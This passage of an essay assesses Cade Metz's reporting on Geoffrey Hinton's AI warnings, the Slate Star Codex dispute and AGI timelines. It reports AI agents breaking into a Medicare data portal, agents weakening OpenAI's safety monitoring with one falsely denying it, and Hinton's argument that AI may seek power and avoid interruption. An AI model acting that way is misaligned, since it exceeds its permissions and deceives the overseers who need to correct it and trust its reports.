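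The second argument concerns control. Rothman (2023), in *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built*, a New Yorker profile published that November, quoted Hinton as saying that getting more control is a subgoal that "helps with almost all goals." A system running a business will do better with more money, more computers and fewer people able to interrupt it, so if it plans well enough, it may seek power without being told to. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, replies that a desire to dominate does not come with intelligence, and that engineers can build systems whose objectives keep them under human direction. The two disagree over whether anyone can reliably specify those objectives in a system more capable than its designers. The Times article left this disagreement out and mentioned only the danger of unexpected behavior learned from data.

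Metz gave the opposing view one sentence, writing that many experts, including many of Hinton's students and colleagues, called the threat hypothetical, but he named none of them. Sutskever, the former student who features most in the article, was by then OpenAI's chief scientist. Two months later he announced a team there to work on controlling superintelligence.

Metz himself also called Hinton a "doomsayer," which is too strong. In the University of Toronto's *The Godfather in Conversation*, Hinton said, "Nobody really knows what's going to happen," and described himself as just sounding the alarm.

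### Why Hinton said he left

Hinton objected to the article on Twitter the same day. Neowin's *Geoffrey Hinton, the "Godfather of AI", has departed Google* (2023) reproduces his post, in which he wrote that Metz "implies that I left Google so that I could criticize Google." He wrote that he had left to talk about the dangers of AI "without considering how this impacts Google," and that Google had "acted very responsibly."

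Metz never wrote that Hinton left Google in order to criticize it, the motive Hinton denied. He wrote that Hinton had quit so that he could speak freely about the risks of AI, which is nearly what Hinton said. But Metz also wrote that Hinton had joined critics who accused the companies of racing toward danger, and that Hinton had not wanted to criticize Google or other companies publicly until he had quit. A reader could easily infer the denied motive from those sentences together.

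Other journalists mostly did not suggest that Hinton left Google to criticize the company. Smithsonian Magazine's *The 'Godfather of A.I.' Now Warns of Its Dangers* said he left to speak more freely about his concerns. Popular Science's *'Godfather of AI' quits Google to talk openly about the dangers* came closer, saying he wanted to criticize the industry more freely, but it did not single out Google.

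So the implication is there, but faint, and Hinton's complaint is a fair clarification that doesn't show Metz misreported him. Their accounts conflict more sharply over Google's conduct. Metz wrote that Hinton considered Google a "proper steward" of the technology until the previous year, and that it was now racing to match Microsoft's chatbot. Hinton's post put no such time limit on his approval of Google. Only two words of Metz's sentence are in quotation marks, so nobody without the recording can tell whether Hinton softened his view or Metz made it sound more critical.

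### Regret, dates and odds

Fortune (2023) dropped the important qualification "a part of him" the same day, writing that Hinton regretted the work to which he had devoted his life. Later that week, Hinton told PBS NewsHour that the Times reporter had tried very hard to get him to say he had regrets, and that he had eventually admitted to slight ones. He added that doing the research had been reasonable at the time. At a conference in 2025, he said he didn't feel that guilty because AI might have come "a week or two" later without him, according to TMTPost's *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*.

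Hinton gave Metz the same excuse in 2023, when he said that somebody else would have done the work if he hadn't. Metz quoted him accurately, but regret was a small part of what Hinton thought, and people remembered it because it appeared near the top of the article.

The shorter timeline has held up much better as a report of his views. Within days of the article, Hinton wrote on Twitter that he expected AI to surpass people in 5 to 20 years, though without much confidence. He gave the same range for AGI in August 2025, as quoted in *The 'godfather of AI' reveals the only way humanity can survive* (2025). Metz's article had already reported the drop from his earlier estimate of 30 to 50 years, though some coverage, including MacDailyNews' *'Godfather of AI' warns artificial general intelligence may arrive years sooner* (2025), treated the August estimate as a new acceleration. If anything,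 the forecast had moved later, from 2028–2043 to 2030–2045, and neither period has passed yet.

Metz's article gave no probability of catastrophe. Hinton has since put the chance of catastrophic harm to humanity at 20 percent within 20 years, according to Digital Watch. Spread evenly, that is about 1.1 percent a year, so even if he is right, there is a 97 percent chance that any given three years will pass without disaster. The absence of a catastrophe since 2023 is therefore almost no evidence for or against his estimate. "Doomsayer" also seems an odd label for someone who thinks humanity will probably avoid catastrophic harm over those 20 years.

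### Systems that run their own code

Hinton feared that people would let AI systems run the code they write. This is the easiest of his fears to check, and he was right. In 2023 people mostly copied a chatbot's code and ran it themselves. By 2026 companies routinely used agents that write a program, run it, read the error messages and try again for hours, often with access to other computers.

He was also right that such systems would sometimes do things nobody had intended. By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had disclosed 19 cases of misbehavior by its agents. In one case, in June, an agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Australian government learned of it only in September, according to Information Age. The prime minister considered the direct effects minor but the incident unacceptable. ABC News reported on two later cases in which agents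 treated ordinary instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring, and one of the agents then falsely denied having done so.

These incidents are far from a threat to humanity, and 19 cases are little evidence of how often agents misbehave, because OpenAI chose what to publish and nobody outside knows how many tasks went smoothly. They also don't show which of Hinton's explanations is correct. An agent that disables a monitor might have learned the behavior from its training data, or it might have found that the monitor was keeping it from its goal. OpenAI suggested that its agents might simply have been too persistent, but said that it had no satisfying explanation. The incidents confirm Hinton's warning about unintended behavior, but whether he is right about human survival is still an open question.

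### Whose view changed

*Genius Makers* portrays Hinton mainly as a man whose patience paid off. According to the publisher's description, he and Hassabis disagreed about how quickly machines would match the brain, but a McKinsey primer for executives from about that time cited both men as saying that AGI was nowhere close. Metz would have been wrong to portray Hinton in 2021 as afraid of imminent superintelligence.

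The main change was in Hinton's own view. He told Steven Levy of Wired that he had "suddenly flipped" in his view that the brain was better, according to *Can AGI Think?*, a summary of their interview. He had worried about controlling AI since at least 2015, when he told the New Yorker that less intelligent things do not have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones. But he did not expect AI to reach that point before 2070, and he said he continued the research because the prospect of discovery was "too sweet." *Geoffrey Hinton's Warning* reports that on a more recent podcast he challenged people to name one case of the dumber thing in control. Between those interviews, he had changed his mind about how soon the problem would arrive.

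Metz's emphasis also changed. In December 2023, he and three colleagues retold the history of the AI industry in *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023). Their account opens at Musk's birthday party in July 2015, where Musk and Page argued about whether AI would destroy humanity, whereas *Genius Makers* opens with the auction of Hinton's company. Both events took place years before Metz finished the book, but by the end of 2023 the argument seemed the better place to start.

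## Articles on people who expect superhuman AI: Slate Star Codex and the AGI debate

By the time Musk and Page argued in 2015, the Rationalists had been discussing the same danger for years. Their community formed around essays on clear thinking that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, published online in the late 2000s. Yudkowsky thought AI might destroy humanity and wanted to attract people who would reason carefully about the danger. Many of his readers also followed Slate Star Codex, a blog about medicine, politics and AI by a psychiatrist who used the name Scott Alexander. Metz's article about the blog, "Silicon Valley's Safe Space," appeared in the Times on February 13, 2021, a month before *Genius Makers*.

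### The dispute over Alexander's name

Metz had approached Alexander in June 2020. In the notice that replaced his blog, Alexander (2020) wrote that Metz had told him to expect a "mostly positive piece" about how the blog was a gathering place for people in tech and had been ahead of most on the coronavirus. But Metz had also learned Alexander's surname and intended to print it. Alexander feared that strangers would stalk him and that his patients would read his blog, which he believed would interfere with their treatment. He deleted the blog in protest. More than 7,500 people signed a petition, *DontDoxScottAlexander.com*, urging the Times to leave the name out. Alexander then quit his job and resumed blogging under his full name a few weeks before the article came out, so his surname was already public when Metz printed it.

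Metz defended his position in March 2024 to Zack Davis, a blogger from the community, who published the exchange as *My Interview With Cade Metz on His Reporting* (2024). Metz said that the Times withholds facts only for a very good reason, such as when someone is in a war zone, and that he had found Alexander's full name in less than five minutes. But Metz had started from the blog, and Alexander was worried about patients who already knew his name and could find the blog with a single search once the Times had printed it. When Davis asked what public interest the surname served, Metz answered that Alexander was influential, which is a good reason to write about him but doesn't obviously justify naming him.

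People on both sides treated the use of the blogger's real name and the content of the article as a single dispute. *The Framers and the Framed*, from The Scholar's Stage, identified about half a dozen separate questions that they were conflating. Metz could have been wrong to publish the name and still have described the blog accurately.

### Two sentences about Charles Murray

Metz presented Slate Star Codex as a way to understand how the people who run technology companies think. Its readers included Patrick Collison, the chief executive of Stripe, and the investor Paul Graham. Metz also wrote that the blog's tolerance for contentious ideas had attracted people from the far right. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who had spent many hours helping Metz with the article, took its thesis to be that rationalism is a "gateway drug" to dangerous beliefs.

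The most disputed passage concerns the political scientist Charles Murray, whose book *The Bell Curve* connected race with IQ. Metz told readers about that argument in the same sentence in which he wrote that Alexander had "aligned himself" with Murray in a blog post. His next sentence cited a second post, where Alexander had noted Murray's belief that Black people "are genetically less intelligent than white people." Both sentences are literally true, but together they imply that Alexander agrees with Murray about race.

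The show notes for the podcast *Slate Star Codex Versus The New York Times* identify the two posts. The first, from May 2016, is about poverty. In a paragraph that doesn't mention race, Alexander wrote that he and Murray both doubted that a 55-year-old trucker from Kentucky could learn to code, and both favored a guaranteed basic income.

The second post, Slate Star Codex's *Against Murderism*, from June 2017, is about what people mean by "racism," which could be a hateful motive, a belief that some race is inferior, or any action that harms minorities. Alexander argued that in practice they mostly mean the motive, and he used Murray as an example. Some critics say that Murray's claim could be used to justify racism, which would be an odd thing to say if they meant the claim itself by "racism." Alexander described Murray's belief in that passage without endorsing or rejecting it.

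In *Statement on New York Times Article* (2021), Alexander called the passage a "weirdly brazen type of falsehood" and said that he had only agreed with Murray on an unrelated subject. "Unrelated" is a slight overstatement. In the same paragraph, he wrote that neither of them would "dare reduce all class differences to heredity," which suggests that both thought heredity explained some of them. But a role for heredity in class differences is not evidence about the causes of racial differences. If a gardener sows the same mixed seed in rich soil and in poor soil, genes will explain much of the height difference within each plot, while the soil will explain the whole difference between the plots.

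When Davis put the objection to him, Metz replied, "It's also true that what I wrote was true." He said he had done a lot of reporting for the story, not all of which was published, and that Alexander and his community were often "dancing around those areas." Several people who commented on the interview thought Metz had guessed Alexander's opinion correctly but cited bad evidence for it. After the article appeared, Topher Brennan posted screenshots of a 2014 email as evidence of Alexander's private views. Brennan insisted the screenshots were real, and Alexander declined to discuss the email with Newcomer's *Weekend reading*.

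None of this justifies the passage. If Metz had good evidence of what Alexander believed about race, he should have stated the belief and given the evidence, so that readers could judge it and Alexander could answer. Instead he cited a post about poverty. Hinton also complained in 2023 about an implication, but it was faint and close to what Hinton had said. Metz's implication about Alexander was a grave accusation, and the post he cited does not support it.

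### Other criticism, and a defense

Matthew Yglesias, who thought the article was terrible, pointed out in his newsletter Slow Boring that Metz did not need to stretch the evidence. Alexander had openly published provocative opinions on racial politics, including a calculation that the bus fare people spent getting to Black Lives Matter protests could have saved ten times as many Black lives if donated to a malaria charity. Yglesias summarized the article as a faulty syllogism: influential people in Silicon Valley read the blog, the blog contains views on race and gender that progressives dislike, so Silicon Valley is a hotbed of racism and sexism.

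Aaronson (2021), in *A grand anticlimax*, found no false statements in the article but objected to 14 choices of wording or omission. For example, Metz called Yudkowsky a "self-described AI researcher" and didn't mention that recognized experts such as Stuart Russell credit him with a central role in AI safety. Metz also left out the community's early warnings about the coronavirus, though he had told Aaronson they were part of his reason for writing the article. Aaronson said he had made all 14 points to Metz beforehand. If so, more interviews would not have fixed these problems, because they came from Metz's choices about what to use.

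Metz interviewed Kelsey Piper, a Vox journalist and Rationalist. She told Davis that she and Metz had discussed whether the blog led people to right-wing extremism, and that she had suggested he test this by looking at its annual reader survey or at traffic to right-wing sites. In the article, Metz reported that she felt discussing both critics and supporters could be unfair. Metz says he checked this sentence with her before publication and that she objected only afterwards. Piper remembers making a different and better complaint, about journalists who quote one person on each side without finding out who is right.

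In Noahpinion's *Silicon Valley isn't full of fascists*, the economist Noah Smith argued that the data didn't yet show Slate Star Codex's supposed influence. He pointed out that technology companies had supported the Black Lives Matter protests and banned Donald Trump from their platforms. That evidence is weaker now, since Musk and several other prominent technology figures backed Trump in 2024. But their support doesn't show that the blog moved executives to the right, especially since its author says he voted for Joe Biden. Metz never specified what influence he expected the blog to have, so the political part of his thesis is too vague to be judged right or wrong.

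The article also had defenders, including the technology journalist Eric Newcomer, who spoke in its favor on the audio app Clubhouse. Boing Boing's *Silicon Valley investor called for far right mob to harass vulnerable journalists* (2021) called the article a mess but considered its overall thesis, that technology titans are friendly with the far right, serious. A newspaper can also reasonably examine what powerful people read, even if they dislike the attention. That justifies the choice of subject, but it doesn't excuse the passage about Murray.

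### The Rationalists and the AI laboratories

Metz's reporting on AI was much better supported. He reported that Yudkowsky had introduced Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, who went on to found DeepMind, to the investor Peter Thiel, whose firm then put money into their company. He also reported that both DeepMind and OpenAI had hired from the Rationalist community. He wrote that Hassabis and Legg thought AI could turn against humanity and, because of this, felt they were among the few people prepared to build it safely. Aaronson complained that this sentence made a concern for safety sound vaguely sinister. It does, but it also captures how strange it is that some of the people most afraid of the technology hurried to build it.

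Later evidence has supported Metz on the community's importance. He told Davis that Slate Star Codex came up in OpenAI's response to Musk's 2024 lawsuit. The emails OpenAI published then included one from January 2016 that linked to a post in which Alexander questioned the company's plan to share its work openly. Ilya Sutskever discussed the post's argument with Musk and Sam Altman, and wrote that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI. The founders were taking Alexander's arguments seriously within weeks of starting the company, though one email can't show that the post changed OpenAI's policy.

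In April 2025, Alexander, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and several others published "AI 2027," a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon far surpasses people. In one of its two endings, the AI kills everyone. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the open letter "Pacing the Frontier," which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The letter is weaker evidence of Rationalist influence than the scenario, because people can come to the same worry in other ways, as Hinton did. Still, a concern that had seemed peculiar to one subculture in 2021 was by then common in the industry. Metz's implied prediction that this community would matter to AI proved correct.

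Readers of the 2021 article learned who feared AI and whom those people knew, but not why they feared it. Metz left out the argument for why a capable system might seek control, as he would with Hinton in 2023. Without that argument, the fear seems to be another eccentricity, like living in group houses. The Asilomar article had a similar gap, since its headline was dismissive of superintelligence and focused on jobs instead. Metz was hardly alone in this, as even Yglesias, who wanted readers to take Rationalist ideas seriously, wrote that he did not find their extinction scenarios particularly enlightening.

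### From politics to religion

Metz returned to the Rationalists on August 4, 2025, with "The Rise of Silicon Valley's Techno-Religion," about their winter solstice ceremony and Lighthaven, their meeting place in Berkeley. He now stated their importance outright, writing that the technology industry was reckoning with their beliefs, right or wrong. But he called their concerns about AI "near-religious," and in an audio commentary he described the case for imminent human-level AI as "an argument based on faith."

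Davis challenged both phrases eight days later, in *My Interview With Cade Metz on His Reporting About Lighthaven* (2025). Metz answered that nobody knew how to get from current technology to a machine that could destroy humanity, and that laypeople needed to hear this. Davis agreed that nobody knew, but thought an uncertain argument from evidence was different from a leap of faith. He cited METR, a nonprofit that measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take a person, and had found that the length of tasks AI could complete was doubling every seven months.

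Metz sensibly replied that the same organization had found that AI tools slowed programmers down, and that trends sometimes stop. He also said that the trends were logarithmic, not exponential, which is wrong because anything that doubles every seven months grows exponentially. At that rate, it would grow by a factor of 2^(16/7), or nearly five, over the 16 months from August 2025 to December 2026. The trend did not stop, and the best models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

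The article annoyed people for opposite reasons. SFist's *NYT Gives Some Slightly Better PR to Berkeley Rationalist Group* (2025) criticized it as too kind because Metz never mentioned the Zizians, an offshoot of the community that had been in the news over arrests. Metz had framed the community in political terms in 2021 and now framed it in religious ones. This was less damaging to the people he described, but it was no more informative about whether they are right.

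Metz was also gathering material for a book on the Rationalists and the AI companies. Davis, in *Conversation Among Cade Metz, Michael Vassar, Jessica Taylor*, recorded a discussion from that October in which Metz said that a brick could also fall on his head and kill him when he left his house. Vassar, who once ran the institute Yudkowsky founded, replied that the probabilities were obviously different. His objection is right, because nobody disputes that both events are possible, and people act on how likely they think each one is.

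### "Unlikely anytime soon"

Metz had set out his own skepticism most fully on May 16, 2025, in "Why We're Unlikely to Get Artificial General Intelligence Anytime Soon." Slashdot's *Why We're Unlikely to Get Artificial General Intelligence Any Time Soon* reproduces much of the argument. Metz reported that many scientists thought AGI would require a new idea beyond neural networks that find patterns in data. Nick Frosst, a founder of the AI company Cohere who had studied under Hinton, told him that current systems merely predict the next word or pixel. Metz himself wrote that the new idea might arrive tomorrow, but that the industry "would need years to develop it." He added that machines struggle with the unexpected and "typically repeat or enhance what they have seen before." He attributed claims that AGI was imminent to statistical extrapolation and wishful thinking.

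His main evidence of expert opinion was a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), an academic society, in which 76 percent of respondents said that scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. Those answers concern one method and don't predict when AGI will arrive. A researcher could doubt that bigger versions of today's systems will be enough and still expect someone to work out what is missing within two years. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher whom Davis mentioned to Metz, expects language models to plateau and more brain-like designs to overtake them. He would fit among the survey's skeptics, but he works on the dangers of AGI.

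Turning a new idea into a product may well take years, but rivals can now copy the product much faster. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, and DeepSeek had a comparable one four months later.

The claim about the unexpected has fared worst. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of puzzles in which the solver has to work out an unfamiliar rule from a few colored grids and apply it to a new grid. Chollet and colleagues reported in May 2025, the month of Metz's article, that OpenAI's o3 model scored 3 percent. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8 percent, according to ARC Prize, which runs the test. Companies may have trained their models on similar puzzles, so the score probably overstates how well AI handles unfamiliar problems in general.

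The Remote Labor Index is harder to prepare for because it consists of real freelance projects. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best AI agent matched or beat a human professional on 2.5 percent of the projects. Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, a large improvement in 13 months, though the model still fell short on most of the projects.

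In the same month, mathematicians used AI to help prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof arguably only enhanced what others had done before, as most human mathematics does. Metz's sentence fairly described the typical chatbot answer in May 2025, but it was not borne out as a reason to expect slow progress.

A result from October 2026 supports Metz's view. Epoch AI, a research group, asked two models to invent an AI training method as good as one that people had recently found and the models had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Inventing such methods is close to the ability that Metz thought was missing, and it matters more than most abilities because an AI that could do it reliably could speed up the development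 of its successors.

The headline's prediction is still unresolved. Metz wrote that identifying AGI is "essentially a matter of opinion," so it is difficult to say what would prove him wrong, and "anytime soon" has no end date. A year and a half after the article was published, AI does far more than it led readers to expect, but still fails at most of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.
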